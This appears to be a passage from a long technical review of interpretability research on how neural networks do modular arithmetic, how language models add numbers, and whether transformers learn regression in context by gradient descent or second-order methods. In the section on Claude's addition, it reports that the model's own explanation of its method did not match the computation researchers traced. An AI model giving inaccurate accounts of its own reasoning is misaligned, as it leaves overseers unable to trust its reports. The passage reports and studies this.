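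Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place m, and the second moves the card in place m′ to place 5. The neuron adds a number that depends on m to a number that depends on m′. For places 1 to 5, the numbers for m might be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the numbers for m′ would be their negatives. The two numbers cancel only if m = m′, in which case the combined shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

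More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks responded to cosets to some degree. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on S₅. When Stander and colleagues reversed the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to 0%, but when they reversed both, it stayed at 100%, as one would expect if the neurons depend on cancellation. They also showed mathematically that neurons tuned to cosets produce much of the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of matrices.

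Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had identified real properties of the neurons but not how the neurons combine. Their account starts from a set of points that the matrices only rearrange. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's value is the position of one corner along a fixed direction after the shuffle. This value comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It is also the same for every shuffle that sends the corner to the same place. Those shuffles form a coset.

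This explains why networks learn one representation of S₅ much more often than another, even though both use four-by-four matrices. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the more common representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each pair of points, so the more common representation requires 25 neurons and the other requires 100.

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each to prove a minimum accuracy. They built an idealised version of a network, calculated how far its correct logit exceeded the others, and checked that the real network's logits differed too little from the idealised ones to change the answer. The proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for all of them, although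 they acknowledge that they may have made it more pessimistic than necessary. They say they understand only about half of the networks.

They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions were therefore weak evidence for the coset account. This also matters for McCracken and colleagues, who used the coset result to suggest that networks learn approximate cosets for every group.

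### How fine a difference makes two algorithms

McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of breadth-first search, which explores a network of points by visiting all of a point's neighbours before moving further out. One version might store the points in a queue and the other in a linked list, but most programmers would say that both use the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole neural network, whereas Zhong and colleagues used it to mean the steps by which a circuit processes a single circle.

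McCracken and colleagues place their shared procedure at Marr's computational level, which concerns what a system computes, but it is better understood as a coarse description of an algorithm. It is more specific than "add modulo n" because it combines evidence from several frequencies, and a lookup table could add correctly without doing that. If the procedure did belong at the computational level, it would be compatible with the claim that there are two algorithms, because Marr's scheme allows different algorithms for the same computation.

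Whether Model A and Model B share an algorithm depends on which of these properties have to match:

| Property | Model A (pizza) | Model B (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Combines evidence from several frequencies | Yes | Yes |
| Variance explained by two components, for one frequency in the first layer | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Handles nearly opposite inputs with only one circle | No | Yes |

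People can accept these measurements and still disagree about the number of algorithms. The coarse description requires only the first property to match. A definition based on intermediate values also has to specify which values count, and a small second-order term might or might not be enough to distinguish two algorithms.

How much detail a researcher needs depends on what they want to predict. They can estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus from the shared procedure alone, but they need the distinction between the clock and the pizza to predict which sums will fail if they remove all but one circle. That is a good reason to keep the distinction, but the evidence from the first layer suggests that it is one of degree, depending on how much of the multiplication a network does before its MLP.

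## Rival accounts of how large language models add

The networks in the clock and pizza dispute learned only modular addition, in which sums wrap around a circle. A pretrained language model picks up arithmetic while learning to predict ordinary text, and ordinary sums do not wrap around. The model could still use circles to compute the last digit of a sum, which comes from adding the last digits modulo 10, but it also has to get the size of the answer right.

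Researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models use no single procedure but a "bag of heuristics", in which each of many neurons responds to its own numerical pattern. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one path that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit.

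| Account | Models | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helix and clock | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing numbers from 0 to 300 |
| Parallel paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mainly 36 + 59, with some sums implied by other kinds of text |

All these models date from 2021 to 2024, and the experiments concern answers that they gave immediately, without writing out any working.

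### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's activations for a number combine a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle of period 10 and a tenth of a turn apart on the circle of period 100. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activations for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations. A polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix's flexibility alone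 does not explain the result.

In GPT-J, attention heads copy both numbers, a and b, to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. When all but about 1% of the neurons were held at their average values, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves that depend on a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of its performance with the real inputs.

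These results support the helix better than the clock algorithm, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the clock's multiplication step. The pizza algorithm would also produce waves that depend on a + b, so researchers cannot tell which algorithm a model used just by finding those waves in later layers. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the researchers think Llama may use additional algorithms.

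### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues first used patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit made up of all the MLPs and a few attention heads accounted for 96% of the model's performance on average across the four operations. This figure measures how close the correct answer's logit comes to the highest logit, rather than how often the model answers correctly. Identifying a circuit that includes every MLP also doesn't explain what the MLPs do.

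The evidence for heuristics comes from individual neurons. The researchers took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 later layers and compared their activity with a list of patterns. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the logits of answers with other properties, and together they raise the logit of the correct answer, 158, the most.

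For each operation, 91% of these neurons matched at least one pattern. However, Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of patterns after looking at neurons' activity, and a match required only 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron most and the prompts that fitted the pattern. Their ablations, in which they switched neurons off, are therefore better evidence. When they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other prompts. They also used the patterns to choose which neurons to switch off for each prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons at random, and in Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer chosen this way left almost no correct answers.

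So the patterns predict which sums a neuron matters for. However, one natural prediction of the account failed. If the model adds up support from separate rules, it might be expected to go wrong when few rules apply, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons did give the correct answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong. The ablations also don't show whether the neurons are independent rules or parts of a coordinated calculation, since removing parts of either would lower accuracy.

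### Two paths through 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons directly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million "features", many of which are easier to interpret, and traced how these features influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

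- The rough path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path has to carry a 1, because the rough estimate supplies the tens digit. The estimate can be wrong by a few units without affecting the answer, but a larger error would make the answer wrong by ten.

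Each path depends on what the researchers call lookup-table features, which work like entries in a memorised addition table. To test the paths, the same team suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36. Claude answered 98, which fits the account neatly because 9 + 9 ends in 8. When the team suppressed the features for the final 9 instead, Claude answered 91, which does not fit neatly because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

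A more convincing test used text that contains no explicit sum. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore contributes to addition in general, and it affects the last digit as the account predicts.

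"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives no figure for the share of Claude's addition that the two paths explain. The researchers gained satisfying insight from their tracing method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. Even in those cases, they say, the paths they found are a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### The method that Claude described

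The researchers also asked Claude for the answer in one word and then asked how it had reached it. Claude described the method children learn at school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. But when the researchers traced how it had answered this version of the question, they found the same features as before, with one path for the sum's rough size and another for its last digit.

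Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, most of which presumably describe the schoolbook method. The model learns to calculate through whatever adjustments to its weights improve its predictions, and nothing in this process requires the explanation to match the calculation.

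The example is good evidence that Claude's description left out the calculation that produced most of its answer. It is weaker evidence that the model did no carrying, since the tracing misses much of what happens inside the model. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found signs of carrying in a different setting, where models add several numbers and write the sum one token at a time. Activations for the same output digit form separate groups depending on the carry from the column to the right.

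### Whether the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp, which includes the helix account, and a heuristic camp. The two camps disagree less than this division suggests, partly because the studies looked at different things.

Both studies tested GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but on different problems. GPT-J answered 80.5% of additions correctly in the helix study, which used numbers up to 99 and included an instruction to output only a number. It answered 23% correctly in the heuristics study, which used numbers up to 300 and no such instruction. Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Only about one in nine pairs of numbers from 0 to 300 has both numbers below 100, so the helix may not apply to most of those pairs.

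The studies also focused on different stages of the calculation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons from about layer 17 onwards. According to the helix account, the model has nearly finished computing the sum by then and is about to turn it into logits. Many of the neurons they describe as heuristics could therefore be reading the answer from the helix.

Periodic features would explain much of what these neurons respond to. A neuron that fires when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 is responding to one position on the circle of period 5. A neuron that fires for a range of answers could be using the straight line or the circle of period 100. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests, based on a small exploratory analysis, that heuristic neurons may be parts of circuits that each handle one digit position, rather than an alternative to them. Nikankin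 and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on periodic features, but regard those features as only part of the mechanism.

Claude's two paths fit this picture as well. On a circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so the circle is better for estimating size than for picking out an exact answer. On a circle of period 10, they are 36° apart and the last digit is easy to read. An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found this division of labour, with slow waves for the size of the answer and fast ones for properties such as whether it is even. (It credits the fast waves mainly to attention layers, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the work in GPT-J.)

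GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the model computing a sum's last digit and its size separately. Of its wrong answers, 74% were exactly ten too low or ten too high, so the last digit was right but the size was wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry. If it were, answers that were ten too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, but they were not.

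The accounts still differ over how the neurons work together. If each neuron applies an independent rule, it should favour answers that fit its own pattern, and the neurons' contributions need not combine systematically. If the neurons carry out addition on circles, all those with a given period should together indicate the position of a + b on that circle, even if each neuron looks like a simple rule. Separating the accounts requires testing both predictions on the same neurons, in the same model and on the same sums.

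### A partial test in 2026

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers ordinary sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle, which would make adding modulo 12 an obvious method. When they copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output 14. Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to produce "February".

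The addition takes place largely in layer 18, where the researchers identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. They form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers, unlike those in networks trained only on modular addition, and Llama uses them even when it answers questions about months.

Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Switching off every other neuron in the layer's MLP reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of large numbers. (The other layers were working normally in both tests, so the 28 neurons do not account for 86% of addition on their own.)

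Some of these neurons look like heuristics when considered individually. One combines a signal that the starting hour is a multiple of 5 with a signal that the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. But the outputs of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points roughly to the correct sum on that group's circle. Removing the two neurons with period 2 also shifted probability from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours, as this account predicts. At least in this layer, the evidence favours a coordinated calculation over a collection of unrelated rules.

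The clock's multiplication could take place in the neurons of Llama's MLPs, each of which multiplies two signals, unlike GPT-J's. In questions about hours, one signal depended mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the number of hours to add in 17 of the 28 neurons, as a clock would require. But in ordinary sums, both signals depended on both numbers, so the clock remains unconfirmed for the task it was supposed to explain.

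Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by moving its activations to new positions on the circles, but they had to make the circles ten times their normal size. Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers are based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The researchers studied one model and mainly one layer, and they did not test whether the circles predict the neurons' effects better than the earlier list of heuristics. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), published two months after their study, still describes arithmetic neurons as a bag of heuristics.

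## Whether transformers trained on regression carry out gradient descent

The rule for adding two numbers is always the same, so a network can learn it during training and store it in its weights. In-context learning is harder to explain because the rule changes from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed. If the network learns each new rule by gradient descent, the small model it fits to the examples can exist only in its activations.

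Researchers have tested this mainly with transformers trained only on in-context regression, rather than with language models trained on text. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y) from a linear function the network has not seen before, followed by a query, an x whose y the network has to predict. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the function is y = 2x, and the answer for x = 3 is 6. In the experiments, x is a list of up to 20 numbers, and the function multiplies each by its own weight and adds the results.

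*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced this set-up with functions that have 20 weights, which 20 examples are enough to determine exactly. A trained transformer had a normalised squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The functions were new, so it could not have memorised the answers. But many procedures for fitting a line to points end up with nearly the same predictions.

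### One gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a model predicts y = wx and its weight w starts at 0. Its error on N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the slope of this error is (1/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. A gradient step subtracts the slope, multiplied by a learning rate η, from the weight. Starting from 0, the new weight is (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the model's prediction for a query q is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢq)

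With the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope of the loss at w = 0 is ½ × (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the weight from 0 to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3.

An attention layer can compute the same prediction without storing w. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from every other position, then adds up the "value" vectors, each multiplied by the result of its comparison. In this example, the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is q, and the total is multiplied by η/N = 0.1. The comparisons give 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the layer outputs 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3.

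This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). It requires linear attention, which uses the comparisons as they are. Standard transformers first apply a softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive numbers that add up to 1.

One step gets only halfway to the correct answer of 6, but the construction also works with several layers. The first layer also subtracts the new weight's prediction from each example's y, so 2 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result, because its second step moves w from 1 to 1.5.

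### Whether training finds this solution

A construction shows only that a network could carry out an algorithm, so evidence that it learns to do so has to come from trained networks. Linear attention can also express methods other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), for example, constructs a linear-attention transformer that approximates the exact formula for the best-fitting line.

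Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts that each gave 10 examples of a function with 10 weights. They compared it with a layer that had the constructed weights and the best learning rate they could find. On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers had the same loss, made almost the same predictions, and responded almost identically to small changes in the query.

Different procedures could produce similar predictions, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the trained weights with the construction. The layer's output depends on the product of two groups of weights, so doubling one group and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After the researchers corrected for this scaling, the trained weights matched the construction closely enough to see by eye.

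They then averaged the two sets of weights, and the loss stayed the same. Averaging the weights of two networks that work differently would usually produce one that works badly. When the researchers increased the range of the inputs, the losses of the trained layer and of gradient descent also rose together. A learning rate that suits inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for bigger inputs, so each step of gradient descent overshoots.

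Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible loss by taking a single gradient step. If the inputs vary equally in all directions with a variance of 1, the best learning rate for n examples and d weights is n/(n + d + 1). For 10 examples and 10 weights this is about 0.48, and it approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. A smaller sample gives a less reliable gradient, so a smaller step works better.

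If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best solution is a preconditioned gradient step, which uses a different step size for each direction. The network stores these step sizes in its weights, so they reflect the typical training prompt rather than the current one.

The proof identifies the best solution but does not show that training reaches it. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proved that training converges to the same solution. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) reached a similar result about the best solution for differently distributed data.

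The match depends on where the descent starts. In most of these experiments, the functions' weights average zero, so zero is a sensible starting point. If they averaged 5, a good learner would start from 5. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* that one layer of linear attention, however many heads it has, cannot in general match a gradient step from a nonzero starting point. It fails because its initial prediction for the query is fixed at zero. When they made that prediction trainable, a single head could match the step.

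One layer's computation can also be described accurately as kernel smoothing, a method that predicts an unknown value from the known values of similar cases. Von Oswald and colleagues point out the close link between this method and gradient descent. When the weight starts at zero, a single gradient step adds up the known y values, each multiplied by how well its x matches the query, so both descriptions refer to the same calculation. They differ from the second step, because gradient descent then works with the errors left by the first.

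### More layers

If each layer took one plain gradient step, a network with five layers of linear attention should do as well as five steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with several layers generally did better than the same number of plain steps. They could match these networks with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. The transformation shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most, so that one learning rate suits all directions better.

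Networks with two and five layers closely matched GD++. In the two-layer network, which used the same weights twice, the averaging test succeeded again. In the five-layer network, where each layer had its own weights, averaging raised the loss. The loss may have risen only because the researchers' simple correction for scaling was inadequate, but the evidence for five layers is still weaker than for one.

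The theory is also weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, GD++ corresponds to a point where the slope of the training loss is zero, but they did not prove that the loss is lowest there. In their three-layer experiments, the loss at the points they analysed was close to zero, so these points may be the best solutions.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested a setup closer to a standard transformer, with each x and y at separate positions. A two-layer network then matched one gradient step, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring position just before performance improved, which suggests that this layer copies each y next to its x and the second layer does the regression. With softmax attention and the usual normalisation of activations, the trained networks still resembled the construction, though less closely.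 Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares

Standard transformers have softmax attention and MLPs, so they could be running a wider range of algorithms. Three of the candidates can be written using two quantities that summarise the examples. For a regression with one weight, these are S, the sum of the squared inputs, and b, the sum of each input x multiplied by its output y. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), S = 5 and b = 10.

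- One gradient step from zero gives w = (η/N)b, which is 1 with a learning rate of 0.2.
- Least squares finds the weight with the smallest squared error, w = b/S = 2.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights, so w = b/(S + λ). With λ = 1, it gives 10/6, or about 1.67.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, showed how a transformer could carry out gradient descent or ridge regression. They then trained transformers of different depths on functions with 8 weights and compared the transformers' predictions with those of each method.

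| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The one-layer transformers were closer to a gradient step than to the other methods, but they did not match it well. The fit was much better for the 16-layer network, whose predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples.

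That comparison concerns only outputs, and gradient descent also reaches the least-squares answer after enough steps. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained probes to find intermediate quantities in a network's activations, this time for functions with 4 weights. The probes could recover b from about the seventh layer and the least-squares weights from about the twelfth. They were inaccurate on the input layer, and much worse at recovering b from a control network that was trained on the same function in every prompt and so did not need to learn from the examples.

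The order fits a network that first summarises the examples and then solves for the weights. But it does not distinguish the three candidates, because all of them use b, and repeated gradient steps lead to the same final weights as least squares. A probe with a hidden layer also did better than a linear one, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a form a linear probe could read. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

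### How convergence rates separate two methods

Two methods can reach the same answer at different speeds. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature, or how the slope changes, so it can choose much better steps.

Iterative Newton's method is a second-order method that avoids dividing by S. It starts with an estimate m of 1/S and repeatedly replaces m with 2m − mSm. The weight at each stage is mb. In the example, starting from m = 0.1 gives a weight of 1, the same as after the first gradient step. The table shows both methods then approaching the correct weight of 2.

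| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Each gradient step halves the remaining error. Each Newton update squares the error, expressed as a fraction of the correct weight, so the fraction goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. Three Newton updates therefore reach the same weight as eight gradient steps in total, and four reach the same weight as sixteen.

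The two accounts therefore predict different rates of progress through a network's layers. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer's result should grow linearly with depth if each layer carries out a fixed number of gradient steps, and exponentially if each layer carries out a fixed number of Newton updates.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested these predictions on a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention, trained on functions with 20 weights. They trained a separate linear readout to get a prediction from each layer, leaving the transformer's own weights unchanged. For each layer, they then looked for the number of gradient steps or Newton updates whose errors were most similar to that layer's errors.

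Between the third and ninth layers, each layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton updates. The number of gradient steps needed to match the layers grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. In the last few layers both methods had converged, so the comparison could no longer distinguish them. The researchers ran a similar analysis on an LSTM, an older type of network, and found that its predictions did not improve from layer to layer. Training separate readouts therefore does not produce steady improvement in every network.

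A second test used inputs that varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half. Such data slows gradient descent severely, because a learning rate small enough for the steep directions is far too small for the shallow ones. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer matched Newton's method after 21 updates, the same number as for ordinary data.

The result is also evidence against the network using the preconditioned gradient descent that Ahn and colleagues found in one-layer networks. The steep directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no step sizes stored in the weights could have suited every prompt. The network must have adjusted to each prompt's curvature while processing it.

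### What matching error curves leave open

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that each layer carries out one plain gradient step, or any small fixed number of them. They are weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, another method that uses curvature, also matched the transformer's progress at a steady rate. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

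They also constructed a transformer that carries out Newton's method, but it needs one layer for each update and uses a simpler form of attention. The trained network progressed by the equivalent of about three updates per layer, so it cannot be running that exact construction. It might perform several updates in each layer or use a different procedure that converges about as fast.

The most direct test would be to look for m, the estimate of 1/S that Newton's method refines (with 20 weights, m is a 20 × 20 matrix). Researchers could probe each layer for m, then change it and check whether later predictions change as Newton's method requires. The curves compare only predictions that the researchers read out from each layer, and the next layer may not use those predictions.

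The boundary between gradient descent and iterative Newton is not entirely clear. Fu and colleagues note that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate iterative Newton and converge as fast. GD++ also corrects for curvature. If "gradient descent" includes such variants, fast convergence does not rule it out. But the more specific claim, that a deep transformer takes plain gradient steps layer by layer, failed.

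### Networks that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Least squares works equally well whether or not its inputs resemble those in earlier problems. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested whether this is also true of transformers. They trained a transformer on lists of 20 numbers that varied in only 10 of the 20 possible directions, then tested it on lists that varied in the other 10.

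Least squares and gradient descent should handle the new directions as easily as the old ones. But the transformer performed well on the old directions and badly on the new ones, and its error rose gradually as the researchers blended one kind of input into the other. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more abrupt decline, with performance staying nearly perfect on familiar data and then collapsing after a moderate shift.

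Hill and colleagues also found that the network's final activations varied mostly along the same two directions for all familiar prompts, while the main directions changed from one unfamiliar prompt to the next. A test based on this pattern accepted 94% of the familiar prompts and 19% of the unfamiliar ones. In a control network trained on all 20 directions, it accepted 91% and 93%, respectively. The pattern indicates whether a prompt resembles the training data, but it does not identify the procedure the network uses.

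These results rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the transformer has learned a regression method that works on any data. They are weaker evidence about how it solves familiar problems, because an attention layer could take correct gradient steps in the 10 familiar directions and still produce nonsense in the others. To carry out a gradient step, the layer needs suitable weights for each direction of the input. If the training inputs never vary along a direction, training doesn't adjust the weights for it, and they keep more or less arbitrary values.

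Hill and colleagues partly anticipate this by comparing the transformer with least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input. The two did not match, so the transformer is not just ignoring the unfamiliar part. But arbitrary weights would not ignore that part either, and would add errors of their own.

In a second version of the experiment, the inputs varied in all 20 directions but the functions' weights were restricted to 10, and the results were very similar. The failure is easier to explain in this version, because a network that uses only those 10 directions can determine the function from 10 examples instead of 20. Training therefore favors ignoring the other directions, which works better on the training functions than ordinary least squares.

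*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) suggests that how general a method a transformer learns depends on how training is set up. It studied a linear transformer that applies its layer repeatedly before answering. Training with more repetitions pushed the network towards a general gradient-descent solver and improved its performance on unfamiliar data, even when its loss on familiar data was already zero. Two networks can therefore perform equally well on the training distribution even if only one has learned the general method.

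The other objection is about precision. When there were more examples than weights, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares, even on familiar data. This is compatible with the earlier finding that transformers perform "comparably" to least squares, because the transformer's error of 0.0006 is small, even though least squares reaches zero. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the transformers' squared error stopped improving at about 0.00001, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent can achieve.

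So a trained transformer does not run an exact copy of either method. It could still run an approximate version, since a network that makes a small error in every update would also stop improving at some point. Training does little to correct such errors, because removing an error of 0.00001 hardly changes the loss. Fu and colleagues offer the same explanation for the slower progress in their network's last layers. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, ridge regression was also much less precise than least squares, so the gap on familiar data is not evidence against a ridge-like procedure.

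### Softmax attention and kernel gradient descent

The strongest results about gradient descent concern linear attention, but standard transformers use softmax attention. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) analysed a single layer of softmax attention on a classification task instead of regression. Each prompt contained labelled points on a sphere, and the network had to use them to predict the class of a new point.

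They showed that softmax attention can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent on a linear model compares two inputs by multiplying them, as in the worked example. The kernel version replaces this product with another measure of similarity, which lets the model learn curved boundaries between classes. In their construction, similarity falls off with distance, and the score of a class is

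c Σ yᵢ exp(xᵢ·q/σ²) / Σ exp(xᵢ·q/σ²)

where yᵢ is 1 for examples of that class and 0 for the others, σ sets how quickly similarity falls off, and c is a constant. The fraction is exactly what softmax attention computes.

Trained linear and softmax layers both closely matched their constructions on new prompts. The softmax layer did better on difficult versions of the task. The researchers attribute this to the similarity measure and to the denominator, which they treat as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

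That adaptive learning rate makes "gradient descent" a looser description here. A step of ordinary gradient descent produces one updated model that can be used for any query, but in the formula the step size depends on how many examples lie near the query, so each query in effect gets a differently trained model. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge a resemblance to methods that predict directly from nearby examples. A weighted vote among the examples would give the same scores, so a close match with the formula is not evidence for one description over the other.

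In two other theoretical results, both for single layers, softmax alters the step but preserves the connection to gradient descent. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention behaves like linear attention when prompts are very long. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a one-layer softmax transformer trained to imitate ordinary gradient descent instead learned a normalised version, which rescales the step.

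### How far the dispute was decided

One layer of linear attention trained on linear regression carries out one step of gradient descent. Training produced the weights that the gradient-descent account predicted, up to a scaling that doesn't affect the output. A layer using another procedure should have had different weights and failed the averaging test. The result is so consistent because, as the proofs show, one gradient step is the best such a layer can do.

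For deeper transformers with softmax attention, the evidence ruled out plain gradient descent with a few steps per layer, which predicted much slower progress than Fu and colleagues measured. Several methods that use curvature remain possible, including some that their proponents describe as gradient descent, and the evidence does not determine which one the networks approximate. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also considers it unclear whether conclusions about simplified networks apply to standard transformers. Whichever method these networks approximate, they apply it reliably only to data similar to their training data.

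## Whether pretrained language models carry out gradient descent on their prompts

The transformers in the regression experiments were trained and tested only on regression problems. A pretrained language model is trained to predict ordinary text, but it can also learn a task from its prompt. For example, given a few film reviews labelled positive or negative, it can label another. Researchers have called this gradient descent too, but they have used the term to make two different claims.

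The inner-model claim is that a transformer can hold a small model, such as a linear regression, in its activations and improve it by gradient descent. The one-layer construction proves that some weights let a transformer do this, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The fine-tuning claim is that a language model responds to the examples in its prompt as if further training on them had adjusted its own weights.

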